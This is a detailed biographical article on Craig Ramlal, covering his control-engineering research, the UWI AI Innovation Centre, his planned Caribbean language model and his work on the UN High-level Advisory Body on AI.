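# Craig Ramlal's career in engineering and AI governance

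## Education, university posts and teaching

Craig Ramlal is an electrical engineer from Trinidad and Tobago who works on control systems and artificial intelligence (AI). He lectures at the St. Augustine campus of the University of the West Indies (UWI), where he is also executive director of the AI Innovation Centre (AIIC). He became known outside the Caribbean in October 2023, when the UN Secretary-General appointed him to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, and he later became chair of a regional task force on AI policy.

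The University of the West Indies (UWI) serves many Caribbean states. It opened in Jamaica in 1948 with 33 medical students and now has five campuses and nearly 50,000 students, according to its press release *The UWI St. Augustine Expands AI Education* (2026). UWI St. Augustine, the campus in Trinidad and Tobago, dates from 1960. It had 12,653 full-time and 4,966 part-time students in June 2026, according to *The University of the West Indies* (2026), a record of the campus by ACTT, the national accreditation council.

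Ramlal's original field, control engineering, is the design of systems that measure their own output and adjust their inputs to reach a target. A thermostat, for example, repeatedly measures a room's temperature, compares it with the chosen temperature, and switches the heating on or off accordingly. Engineers call the rule that turns a measurement into an action a control law. A thermostat's control law is simple, but one for a power grid or a group of robots has to account for delays and for disturbances that nobody can predict exactly. Ramlal's speciality, intelligent control, uses AI methods to handle these problems.

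### Education

Ramlal completed an undergraduate thesis on AI in 2010 and then a master's thesis on intelligent control systems, according to a University of the West Indies magazine profile. By the age of 23 he was publishing on optimisation and control laws. In the profile, he describes that work as a precursor to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. This connection applies to optimal control in general, not just to his papers, because optimal control and reinforcement learning both look for the rule for choosing actions that gives the best results over time.

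He earned his doctorate in electrical and computer engineering some years later. The University of the West Indies engineering faculty's handbook, *Postgraduate Regulations & Syllabuses 2018/2019*, lists only a bachelor's degree and a Master of Applied Science (MASc) for him. The 2020/2021 edition includes the PhD, so he must have finished it between 2018 and 2020.

Accounts differ on where he studied. The University of the West Indies (UWI) says on his staff page that all three of his degrees were part of a programme split between UWI and King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia. A speaker biography published by the organisers of the Big Data Forum, a 2023 event in Trinidad and Tobago, seems to suggest that only his PhD was "split site", meaning that he did part of the work at each university. The faculty handbooks list all his degrees as from UWI alone, which fits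 the speaker biography better. Split-site arrangements are common for doctorates but unusual for a whole series of degrees, and the staff page seems to have been shortened from the older text, losing the link between the phrase and the PhD. This is an inference from wording, however, and the university has kept the broader version on its website.

### University posts

Ramlal was teaching before he had his doctorate. The 2018/2019 handbook lists him as an assistant lecturer in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering, with "Controls" as his subject. By 2020/2021 he was a lecturer.

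He became head of the department's Control Systems Group a little later. Professor Stephan Gift led the group in 2018/2019 and had retired with emeritus status by the time of the *Postgraduate Regulations & Syllabuses 2021/2022*, which still lists no leadership role for Ramlal. The Big Data Forum organisers introduced Ramlal as the group's leader in 2023. That December, Riley's *Global AI, Local Vision*, a profile in the university's magazine, listed two further posts for Ramlal, then 35: coordinator of postgraduate studies and research for the department, and principal investigator of the Intelligent Systems Lab (ISL), the research group he had started.

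The university's *Postgraduate Regulations & Syllabuses 2025/2026* lists Ramlal as a lecturer and "Leader, Control Systems Group". One United Nations magazine has called him a senior lecturer, which is a higher rank, but the handbook lists senior lecturers separately and is the better authority on rank.

### From the Intelligent Systems Lab to the AI Innovation Centre

The ISL began in 2018 with three members and no official standing, and it met in Ramlal's office. He told the University of the West Indies magazine that he had seen people in the region doing AI research, but none of it reached industry. He said the first years were hard because companies in 2019 did not want neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples), money for postgraduate researchers was difficult to find, and the term "artificial intelligence" was unwelcome in most journals. His remark about journals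 probably reflects his own field of engineering, because AI research was thriving in computer science by then.

Ramlal regards 2023 as the turning point, when the UN appointment brought the lab international recognition. The campus principal, Professor Rose-Marie Belle Antoine, then pressed for the lab to become a centre for the whole campus. She argued that AI had to reach every faculty rather than stay inside engineering, and Ramlal says this persuaded him. The university approved the change in July 2025. In the University of the West Indies' *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Centre*, the principal's office describes the centre as an upgrade of the ISL "out of the Faculty of Engineering".

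The public launch followed at a hotel in Port of Spain on Saturday 13 December 2025, according to the University of the West Indies' *Unlocking AI* (2025), although the local press had announced it for the Friday. At the event, the university signed memoranda of understanding with CARICOM IMPACS, the Caribbean Community's security agency, and with a development bank.

Because the AIIC grew directly out of the ISL, some accounts date the centre to 2018. Ramlal has encouraged this. When asked about the centre's origins for the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *UWI sets up AI centre*, he said it "started in 2018" with the founding of the lab. The lab dates from 2018 and the campus centre from July 2025.

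Ramlal said in December 2025 that the AIIC had "56 members or something", and the university's magazine gave the figure as 56 by February 2026. The members work in research clusters, which are small teams with their own leaders. Ramlal counted nine clusters, while the university named eight cluster leaders at the launch. At least six of those eight hold posts in the engineering faculty, according to its 2025/2026 handbook, so the AIIC had not yet fully met Antoine's aim of a centre that crosses all faculties when it opened.

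The department invested in a supercomputer that became the core of the AIIC. Ramlal told the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian that after this initial outlay, the centre must bring in enough money to sustain itself. He calls the method "2R to C", for rapid research to commercialisation. Every cluster has to produce either a commercial product or an initiative that almost immediately benefits ordinary people. This rule addresses his old complaint about research that never leaves the university, but it could also make long theoretical projects harder to justify.

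The University of the West Indies describes the AIIC as the Caribbean's largest hub for AI research, development and training in *UWI St Augustine Launches Caribbean’s Premier AI Hub to Drive Regional Innovation*, and Ramlal has made much the same claim in interviews. The claim may well be true, but neither he nor the university supported it with membership figures for any other Caribbean centre.

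### Short courses and AI degrees

Ramlal regularly teaches control systems to undergraduates and postgraduates. The research group UWI Signals also lists a 2019 paper he co-wrote in *IEEE Transactions on Education* on combining online and classroom teaching in a course on electric machines.

Ramlal's AI teaching reached the general public before it led to a degree. Riley credits him as a driving force behind a set of continuing education courses with few academic entry requirements. The best documented is the University of the West Indies' *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which he was due to teach with two colleagues from 11 January to 15 February 2024. The course offered 20 hours of teaching over six weeks for TT$1,500 and required no prior experience. Students were to study machine learning, reinforcement learning, deep neural networks and natural language processing, attend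 practical sessions and complete a project of their own. They would receive a certificate of participation. The University of the West Indies department also advertised a beginners' course in statistics for AI at the same price that year, and planned more technical courses on data preparation and practical machine learning.

The university's AI degrees were delayed by two years. In December 2023 Riley reported that an MASc and a PhD in AI would start in the 2024/2025 academic year. The 2025/2026 faculty handbook has no AI degree in its table of contents and does not include AI among the 17 subjects in which the faculty offers research degrees. In July 2026 the University of the West Indies announced the MASc, a Master of Philosophy (MPhil) and the PhD as new programmes with a first intake in September 2026. The broadcaster TTT gives the same month in its summary of an interview with Ramlal,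 *Building The Caribbean's AI Future With UWI*.

In December 2025, Ramlal had described five programmes to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian: the three degrees, a postgraduate certificate and a postgraduate diploma. The July announcement covered only the degrees, though the university accepts the certificate as one route into the MASc.

The MASc is the entry point for most students. The University of the West Indies department requires 36 credits, with 18 from compulsory taught courses, 9 from electives and 9 from a research project. Full-time students take two years and part-time students three. The compulsory courses range from mathematics and data engineering to machine learning and commercial applications, and one covers the philosophy, policy and ethics of AI. Intelligent control, Ramlal's subject, is an elective. Applicants can enter with an honours degree in engineering, computer science,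 the natural sciences, statistics or a closely related field, and others may qualify by taking extra courses first. The department combines online and classroom teaching so that people with jobs can attend. Graduates can go on to the MPhil and then the PhD.

These qualifications are technical, and Ramlal has said they came first deliberately because, in his view, the region needed people who could build AI systems before it needed a wider range of AI degrees. An interdisciplinary master's degree for non-technical professionals is to follow, with subjects such as AI and policy, AI and climate, and AI and project management.

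He is also trying to help employers verify the AI skills that applicants claim. Companies in the Caribbean have no standard way to do this, he told the university's magazine, and no trusted body to do it for them. The AIIC is building the Caribbean AI Talent Exchange to fill that gap. Its value will depend on whether employers accept the centre's assessments, particularly when it assesses its own graduates.

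### Views on AI in education

Ramlal separates what universities must do about AI now from what they might build later. In a Trinidad and Tobago Guardian article, Ramlal wrote that the immediate task is to decide how to respond when students use large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce language. The aim is to protect the integrity of students' work.

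Ramlal's longer-term interest is in modifying the model and the software around it to support a course's learning outcomes, meaning what a student should be able to do by the end. He describes the global norm as using a general-purpose model as one more tool within existing teaching. If a student is stuck on a circuit problem, a general chatbot will usually supply the solution if asked. A system designed around the outcome "can analyse a circuit" might instead prompt the student for the next step and check it without giving the answer. Ramlal warned that bringing language models into a course badly can significantly degrade the quality of teaching.

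The fullest case for this approach is in a funding proposal from his department that names him as the contact, the University of the West Indies' *Scalable Safe Artificial Intelligence for Online Learning*. It lists four objections to using commercial chatbots as they come:

- Poorly chosen training data can introduce bias and spread disinformation.
- The systems hand over information without a model of how students build up knowledge.
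- Student data leaves the university's own platform, which raises privacy problems.
- The service can go offline, and the university has no control over when.

The department asked donors for US$97,696 to make improvements. About US$59,000 would pay for adapting and running language models over two years, US$10,000 for hosting and supporting software, and about US$28,000 for safety testing and further training on human feedback.

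The plan would have met some of these objections more fully than others. Building teaching methods into the system would have directly addressed the complaint about mere information. But the department intended to adapt existing models, which would keep much of any bias from their original training. It also intended to rent computing power and web hosting from outside companies, so student data could still leave the campus and an outage could still interrupt a class, even if the university had more say over the terms.

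Ramlal's advice to other universities is less demanding. *Ensure AI serves institutions, not the other way around* (Ramlal, 2025), published on the *Times Higher Education* website, urged administrators to choose tools that fit their institution's values and to publish plain summaries of how those tools reach their recommendations. He also advised them to collect only the student data they need, encrypt it, and teach staff and students how algorithmic bias arises. He accepted researchers using commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini for literature reviews, provided that a person checks the results, and he favoured adaptive platforms, which adjust lessons to each student as they work.

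In his article, Ramlal presents automation as a way to free teachers for debate and personal feedback. The department, however, told donors in its proposal that AI could handle tutoring and marking far more cheaply than full-time staff, and promised higher quality "with less staffing". A university could use the same software for either purpose, and whoever controls its budget would choose between them.

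## Research from control systems to language models

Craig J. Ramlal's earliest papers in dblp, a computer science bibliography, date from 2014. Two are about software for organising scientific knowledge, and the third is about iterative learning control, a method for machines that repeat the same task. He was still publishing on iterative learning control in 2020. By then he had also begun to use neural networks to inspect power equipment, and his lab later turned to language models.

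### Iterative learning control

Iterative learning control is much older than Ramlal's work. Rogers, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Learning Control*, place the first substantive paper nearly five decades before their own. A typical user of the method is a warehouse robot that picks up an object, sets it on a conveyor and returns for the next, an example from *Iterative learning control with applications in energy generation, lasers and health care*. An ordinary controller with fixed settings would make much the same errors on every trip. An iterative learning controller stores the error from one trip and uses it to correct the next. In its simplest form, the rule is:

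next input = last input + gain × last error

The error is the target minus the output, and the gain sets how strongly the controller reacts to it. Suppose a machine's output is always twice its input, the target is 10 and the gain is 0.3. The first input is 0, which gives an output of 0 and an error of 10. The second input is 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, which gives an output of 6 and an error of 4. The third input is 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2, which gives an output of 8.4 and an error of 1.6. Each run leaves 40% of the previous error. A gain of 0.5 would reach the target on the second run, while any gain above 1 would make the error grow.

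Gains are harder to choose in practice because the input is a sequence of values and a change early in a run affects the rest of it, so errors spread within each run as well as from one run to the next. In *Iterative learning control schemes for a class of nonlinear systems* (2014), Ibrir and Ramlal worked out mathematical conditions for choosing gains that work in certain systems whose output is not simply proportional to their input. They tested the design on the speed of an electric motor with uneven friction and reported satisfactory results in real time.

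Ramlal later applied the method to electricity grids. A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand, so operators constantly adjust generators to hold it steady. UWI Signals lists a 2019 paper on this problem in *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems*, with Ramlal as first author and three co-authors. According to its title, the design is decentralised, so separate controllers handle different parts of the grid. It combines iterative learning with fuzzy logic, which uses graded categories such as "slightly low" instead of sharp cut-offs, and allows for communication delays and uncertainty about the grid's physical properties.

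Singh, Ramlal and Rocke (2020), in *Repetitive Learning Frequency Control for Energy Intensive Corporate Microgrids*, studied a company's local power network that supplied industrial processes running in cycles, where demand can nearly repeat from one cycle to the next. Their controller handled these cycles significantly better than a fuzzy controller and a well-tuned conventional one, even when they varied the network's properties. The advantage depends on repetition, because the controller learns from earlier cycles and has none to learn from when a sudden fault occurs.

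### The link to reinforcement learning

Ramlal has called his early work on optimisation and control a precursor to reinforcement learning. Like reinforcement learning, iterative learning control improves through repeated attempts and can work without a complete model of the system. But an iterative learning controller is given a target output, so each error shows whether the output was too high or too low. A reinforcement learning system receives only a reward, which doesn't show the direction of the error. It also learns how to act in many situations, whereas iterative learning control usually refines the input for one task.

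Ramlal's papers were not the first, either. Daneshfar and Bevrani's *Load–frequency control*, which applied reinforcement learning to grid frequency, was submitted in 2009, the year before Ramlal completed his undergraduate thesis.

He also said that reinforcement learning underpins most modern AI training, which overstates its role. Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of text, and developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards to improve their reasoning and behaviour. That stage has become very important, but many other AI systems don't use it. For example, the image detectors that Ramlal helped to build in Estonia learned from photographs in which people had marked the damage.

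### Inspecting power lines in Estonia

According to Ramlal's *Leading with Intelligence*, he and his colleague Arvind Singh co-led a UWI team in 2019 that worked with Tallinn University of Technology and Elering, Estonia's grid operator. The aim was to rate the condition of power lines automatically from photographs. The work led to papers in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The most detailed account is *Data-driven Asset Management and Condition Assessment Methodology for Transmission Overhead Lines* (2022), a doctoral thesis by Manninen, who co-wrote all three papers.

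Ramlal was first author of the 2020 paper. Manninen helped write it and dealt with questions about high-voltage equipment. He was the main author in 2021, when he proposed the idea and developed the method, and first author again in 2022.

The system gives each tower a health index from 0 to 5, where 5 is the worst. Each type of defect has a fixed rating, and the tower's index is the rating of its worst defect. A hole is rated 5 and a very fine lengthwise crack is rated 2, so a concrete pole with both gets a 5. Manninen estimated that the probability of failure for a 110-kilovolt tower rises from 0.08 at an index of 4 to 0.89 at 5.

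The 2020 detector was limited to holes in concrete poles. It used YOLOv2, a neural network that draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. With a minimum score of 0.5, it found every hole that inspectors had photographed up close. It missed some holes in photographs taken from further away, even when the team lowered the minimum to 0.2, which also produced false alarms in other images.

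Manninen, Ramlal and colleagues (2021), in *Toward automatic condition assessment of high-voltage transmission infrastructure using deep learning techniques*, moved on to several types of defect and compared three detectors. The results in the thesis cover 200 test cases:

| Detector | Correct health index | Too severe | Too mild |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv2 | 165 | 29 | 6 |
| SSD | 113 | 58 | 29 |
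| Faster R-CNN | 112 | 79 | 9 |

YOLOv2 gave the correct index in 82.5% of cases and recognised 88 of the 89 cases in the worst condition. The other two detectors were right only about 56% of the time, a weak result given that answering "5" every time would have scored 44.5%. Most of YOLOv2's mistakes were on the cautious side, which makes serious damage less likely to go unnoticed but means staff have to spend time checking false alarms.

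These detectors needed close-up photographs, which usually means sending someone to each tower. In *Multi-stage deep learning networks for automated assessment of electricity transmission infrastructure*, Manninen, Ramlal and colleagues (2022) instead used aerial photographs of the kind survey crews already take when they scan power lines with lasers from the air.

The difficulty was the size of the images. The thesis describes photographs of up to 11,680 by 8,708 pixels, while the detectors worked on images of 512 by 512. Shrinking a whole photograph that far would divide its width by about 23, so a crack 20 pixels wide would become less than one pixel wide. The team got round this in three stages:

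1. A detector finds each tower in a shrunken copy, and the software then cuts that tower out of the full-size original.
2. Another detector finds the tower's parts, including its concrete pole and its insulators, which keep the current in the wires from reaching the tower. The software cuts these out at full resolution too.
3. Separate detectors look for broken insulators and for holes, cracks and crumbling concrete. A pole is about 20 times as tall as it is wide, so the software divides it into squares instead of squashing it into one.

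The team trained three different networks for each task. Because the networks tended to miss different objects, combining their results found more of them.

Manninen used 331 images for finding towers, 689 for tower parts, 509 for broken insulators and 249 for damaged concrete. He used about 80% of each set for training and the rest for testing. Two of the three networks were nearly perfect at finding towers, while the third found about 80% of them. The combined networks were also nearly perfect at finding tower parts and broken insulators.

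Damaged concrete was harder to detect, especially cracks. In one photograph the system found the holes and the crumbling concrete, but it also twice reported cracks in the background, with about 50% confidence. The team had put every kind of crack into a single category, and Manninen concluded that accurate detection would need more training data. The test images contained only 23 cracks, so each missed crack would lower the detection rate by more than four percentage points.

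The software also identifies the tower in each photograph by comparing GPS positions. Manninen checked this with 1,871 photographs that inspectors had taken on tablets. The recorded position was within 20 metres of the correct tower for 89% of them, but more than 100 metres away for about 9%.

Ramlal says the finished algorithms let grid operators decide where to direct their effort before a blackout. The thesis supports a narrower claim, describing how inspectors used the health index across nearly the whole Estonian grid in 2018 and 2019, but on foot and by selecting defects on a tablet. It gives test results and example photographs for the image detectors but does not describe any routine use of them.

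### Transformers, ventilators and robots

Ramlal has continued to work on fault detection at UWI. Engineers can check a power transformer by sending a weak signal through it at many frequencies, because damage to its windings changes the response. They normally have to switch the transformer off first, and an expert reads the results by eye. *Narrow Band Frequency Response Analysis of Power Transformers with Deep Learning* (2023), which Ramlal co-wrote, tested whether neural networks could find faults from a small part of the frequency range. If so, engineers might be able to monitor a transformer while it is running.

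The researchers simulated 24,000 cases based on the dimensions of a real transformer design. In some narrow bands, the networks did almost as well as they did with the full range, and they found faults where human experts could not. The simulation leaves out noise and other variations that measurements from a working transformer would include. dblp lists another paper on transformer faults by Ramlal and two colleagues, dated 2025.

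During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, Ramlal was principal investigator of a UWI project to develop ventilators, breathing-support devices, air decontamination systems and robots that disinfect rooms with ultraviolet light. He writes that the robots and decontamination systems used machine learning to plan cleaning according to the room and its airflow. The team worked with the Ministry of Health and researchers from the University of Florida. Ramlal says the team developed and implemented the systems, and UWI St Augustine's *Dr. Craig Ramlal* also credits him with the ventilators. Neither account covers how many machines the team built, how they performed in tests or whether any hospital used them.

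In 2022 Ramlal worked with researchers at Rutgers University on a team of robots that carry an object on a flexible sheet stretched between them. The robots have to coordinate because each one's movement changes the shape of the sheet and can make the object slide. He used reinforcement learning and optimisation. He says the robots can lift, rotate and transport objects of any shape, but he gives no test results. The dblp bibliography lists no paper by him on the project, although it also omits several of his power-grid papers. The work led him to ask how such teams could withstand wireless hacking, and his postgraduate students have since studied the same problem in convoys of self-driving electric vehicles.

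### A Caribbean language model

Ramlal's lab is also building a language model for the Caribbean. In an interview for *The Caribbean and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a magazine from the UN's regional economic commission (ECLAC), he said the region lacks the computers to develop very large models and has no good reason to try. He objected to their energy use and environmental impact, and said it is difficult to collect so much data ethically. He wants small models that can run in government data centres or on personal computers.

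The lab intends to train its model from scratch, starting with a network whose parameters, or internal values, are random and using only text that the lab has chosen. The usual alternative, called fine-tuning, is to continue training another organisation's model on local text.

One of Ramlal's reasons is ownership. He told ECLAC that Caribbean people would completely own the models, and he plans to let companies use and sell products based on them without restriction. Another is that foreign systems may fit the region badly. He told the University of the West Indies magazine that Caribbean users must accept a poor fit or pay for changes in scarce foreign currency. His best evidence comes from his lab's work restoring old pictures and videos, in which researchers found that leading tools had trouble with darker skin, local facial features and religious symbols.

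Fine-tuning would meet some of these aims with much less computation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training text. Training a small model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of Caribbean text would take 6 × 10¹⁷, or 200 times fewer. These sizes are illustrative, because Ramlal did not give the size of his model in either interview.

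Finding enough text may be a bigger problem than computing power. Twenty billion tokens is roughly the text of 150,000 long books. ECLAC cites a UNESCO finding that 71.2% of small island developing states lack good data for AI. The lab could add text from elsewhere, but the model would learn much of its language from the same foreign sources as competing models.

Small models that others have trained can also run on a personal computer, so modest hardware is not a strong reason to start from scratch. Many of these models are licensed for commercial use. Starting from scratch does give the lab control over all the training data and lets its researchers learn how to build a model. Fine-tuning looks like the better choice for a product that people could use soon. Ramlal's own department planned to adapt existing models for its online tutoring system.

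In February 2026, more than a year after Ramlal first described the plan to ECLAC, the University of the West Indies magazine reported that the lab's model was still in development. It gave no release date or test results. dblp, whose list of his papers runs to 2025, includes none on language models. Until the lab publishes a comparison with a fine-tuned model of similar size, outsiders cannot tell whether training from scratch has produced a better fit for the region.

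### Byte-level models and measures of AI risk

Ramlal's 2024 slides, *Advancing Caribbean Innovation with AI*, list several other projects at the lab, including one on byte-level networks. Most language models divide text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but a byte-level model reads bytes, the basic units in which computers store text, which have only 256 possible values. This could suit a small Caribbean model because it needs fewer parameters. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, with 1,024 parameters for each, takes up about 51 million parameters, compared with about 262,000 for bytes. The model would also not have to represent Creole words with several spellings using a vocabulary that someone else had built mainly from standard English. However, it would have more steps to process, since "Port of Spain" is 13 bytes but perhaps three tokens. The slides give only the project's title, and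 Ramlal has not said whether the Caribbean model will use this method.

The slides also listed a "Quantitative Risk Framework for AI systems". To explain the idea, Ramlal told the University of the West Indies magazine that ethics is usually qualitative and that this "doesn't stand up in court". His researchers therefore want numerical measures of safety and accountability. He overstates the legal point, since courts often apply qualitative standards such as reasonable care. Numbers could still help a court or regulator compare two systems or check whether a company has met a limit.

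He has not published the framework's formulas, but engineers commonly calculate risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it would cause. In the Estonian research, Manninen could estimate how often towers fail because he had records of 277 past failures, and he could price the resulting power cuts. A new AI system has no such history, and harms such as unfair treatment are hard to price.

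Numerical measures can also contain personal judgements. In the 2023 transformer study, Ramlal and his co-authors weighted dangerous faults more heavily when they scored their networks. They set the weights by asking testing staff and acknowledged that the values were subjective. An AI risk score would involve similar choices about which harms matter most, so people would need to see the weights to judge it.

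## The UN advisory body on AI

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed Ramlal to the High-level Advisory Body on AI. The group's job was to recommend how countries should govern AI together, for example by sharing scientific evidence or agreeing on common standards. UN member states were free to adopt, change or ignore its recommendations.

### Selection and membership

The idea for the body dates from UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The UN called for nominations in August 2023 and let people nominate themselves. According to *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers wanted a balance of regions, genders, ages and disciplines. Guterres launched the body on 26 October. *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance* (2023) reports that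 he said AI could let developing economies skip outdated technologies, but warned that malicious uses could threaten democracy.

Riley put the number of candidates at over 2,000, from 128 countries. Ramlal (2024) put it at more than 1,800, from the same number of countries, in slides for a Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU) meeting. By either count, roughly one candidate in 50 got a place.

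Sources also disagree about the size of the body:

- **32 members:** The United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, an early page about the plan, mentioned "up to 32 experts". ECLAC was still using that figure after the launch.
- **38 members:** This is the number in UWI St. Augustine's *UWI's Dr. Craig Ramlal Appointed to UN Multistakeholder High-Level Advisory Body* (2023). It matches the body's terms of reference, which provide for 38 members plus a "member Secretary".
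- **39 members:** The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* names two co-chairs and 37 others.

The correct total is 39. The extra member was probably Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, because the body's small staff worked from his office.

The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish government official responsible for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Other members included executives from Microsoft and OpenAI, government ministers, lawyers and a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics. Ramlal is the only person on the UN's list with a post at a Caribbean institution.

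*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, states that members served in their personal capacity and not on behalf of their organisations. Riley wrote that Ramlal was pleased to represent the Group of Latin American and Caribbean States (GRULAC), through which the region's governments coordinate at the UN, but this was not his formal position. Because the UN wanted a geographic balance, Ramlal could bring a Caribbean perspective to the discussions. He did not speak for Caribbean governments, which put their own case to the body in May 2024.

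### Ramlal's role and aims

ECLAC's *Artificial Intelligence for Caribbean Sustainable Development* (2023) gives the best account of Ramlal's duties. He belonged to a working group on "Opportunities, enablers, governance and risks" and was due to co-lead the body's engagement on education and lead its engagement on young people and AI. The working group's title covers almost everything the body had to study, so the other two roles better indicate what he did.

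The body held an expert discussion on education on 29 March 2024, the first in a series on different subjects. A session on children followed a week later, but there was none specifically on young people. The published list of sessions does not include their organisers.

Ramlal told Riley that his main aim was to "reduce the disparities between those who can create and use AI" and those who cannot afford to. He said that many developing countries lacked the money to build systems that would benefit them, while richer countries were quickly improving theirs.

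As evidence of this gap, the final report noted that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. The body acknowledged that this was a rough measure, because most such clusters lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs.

### From the interim report to the final report

The body had about two months to produce its first report. Its members met online the day after the launch and in person in New York on 7 and 8 December, and they published the interim report later that month. They did not propose a particular institution at this stage. Instead, they set out seven functions that international AI governance should perform and five principles for any new institution:

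1. It should include everyone and benefit everyone.
2. It should serve the public interest.
3. It should develop alongside rules for data.
4. It should be universal and involve companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments.
5. It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments.

The public could comment until 31 March 2024. Ramlal also urged governments and others to contact him, and told ECLAC that people were welcome to add him on LinkedIn.

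During its one-year term, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reported holding 18 expert discussions with more than 500 participants and receiving more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. About 120 experts answered a survey on the opportunities of AI, and about 350 answered another on its risks. The members met in person in Geneva in March and in Singapore in May.

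The risk survey had 348 respondents from 68 countries. Of these, 71% were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The organisers recruited people through their own networks and by referral, so the result doesn't represent expert opinion in general. Half the respondents came from a UN group made up mostly of Western countries, and only 30 were Latin American or Caribbean nationals. The body reported that many concerns were highest in Africa and in Latin America and the Caribbean, but 30 people are a weak basis for comparing one region with others.

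The advisory body published its final report in September 2024. It argued for UN involvement partly because many countries were absent from other AI governance efforts. Its members looked at seven initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, including 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, had joined none of them.

The body's terms of reference allowed it to make detailed recommendations for a new international AI agency, but the members decided not to recommend one yet. They wrote that governments might need an agency with powers of inspection and enforcement if the risks grew, for instance if developers seemed likely to build AI systems that nobody could control.

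### What Latin American and Caribbean states wanted

GRULAC met the body on 21 May 2024, eight days before the meeting in Singapore. ECLAC reported that the states were worried about a widening AI divide, their dependence on foreign technology, and their inability to protect people and local businesses from outside corporations. They asked for a regional framework for governing AI, a public international fund to expand opportunities in the region, and sovereignty over the data the region produces and exports.

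The final report met the request for a fund most directly. The proposed fund would help countries obtain computing power, data and testing tools, but the members stressed that it would not guarantee access to the most advanced computers.

The body's proposal on data differed from what the states had asked for. It was a global framework with common standards for the data used to train AI, including rules on where the data came from and fair payment for its use. The framework would not create new rights over data, and it was partly meant to make sharing across borders easier, whereas a government seeking control over exported data might want tighter limits.

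A regional governance framework was not among the recommendations. Ramlal later worked on common Caribbean policies through a separate task force.

### The recommendations and the Global Digital Compact

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, on 22 September 2024, days after the final report appeared. Its Objective 5 concerns the international governance of AI. *Craig Ramlal*, published by IIC, an organisation for debate on communications policy, repeats a claim by Ramlal's university that the body's recommendations "formed objective 5".

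The order of events makes this doubtful, because a first draft of the Compact was already public in early April 2024, and Ramlal went through its AI clauses in his CTU slides on 3 April. *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, by the civil society alliance CADE, covers other parts of the same draft. The table compares the body's seven recommendations with that draft and the agreement governments eventually adopted.

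| Final report, September 2024 | Draft Compact, April 2024 | Adopted Compact, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An independent scientific panel on AI, reporting every year | A panel reporting every six months | Taken up |
| 2. A policy dialogue twice a year | A dialogue every year | Taken up, without a fixed frequency |
| 3. An exchange where standards bodies, companies and others compare AI standards | A call for standards bodies to work together | Changed: a call for cooperation, but no exchange |
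| 4. A network of centres offering training, computing power and data | More training and international partnerships | Changed: partnerships, but no new network |
| 5. A global fund for AI | A US$100 million fund, to start in 2025 | Changed: a request for voluntary financing options |
| 6. A global framework for AI training data | A process on standards for reusing data | Left out: a working group on data governance in general, under Objective 4 |
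| 7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat | An office for digital and emerging technology | Changed: a general digital technology office, outside Objective 5 |

Governments adopted two of the body's seven recommendations largely unchanged and kept weaker versions of three more in Objective 5 of the Compact. The other two, the data and office proposals, led to broader measures elsewhere in the Compact.

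The fund changed the most between the draft and the final agreement. The April draft gave an amount and a start date, but by September governments had agreed only that the Secretary-General should suggest voluntary ways to pay for AI training and resources, taking the body's proposal into account. This was a setback for GRULAC and for Ramlal's aim of narrowing the gap, because a voluntary scheme depends on donors choosing to contribute.

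The body may still have influenced the April draft through its interim report, which came out more than three months earlier. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance* confirms that the organisers always meant the recommendations to feed into the Compact negotiations. Those negotiations could also have influenced the final report, since the members wrote it knowing what governments were already discussing.

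The body helped to shape Objective 5, but member states negotiated it and had drafted most of its main proposals before the final report existed. The word "formed" in Ramlal's official biography is therefore too strong. He was more accurate when he told ECLAC that he was pleased governments had taken up "several of our recommendations".

### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

Governments still had to negotiate how the panel and the dialogue would work. The talks began in January 2025, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, and went through several drafts. One draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited both to non-military uses of AI. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue through resolution 79/325. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on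 AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, noted that countries adopted the resolution by consensus, without a vote.

The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, as the advisory body's members did. It first met on 3 March 2026 and gathered in person in Madrid in April. On 1 July it published a preliminary report on subjects including AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, as warning that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, said humanity would miss the promised gains if it stayed on its current path.

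Soon after the preliminary report came out, Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the report's definition of AI left out the people who design and train the systems. He feared that governments would copy the definition into policies and make it harder to hold developers responsible.

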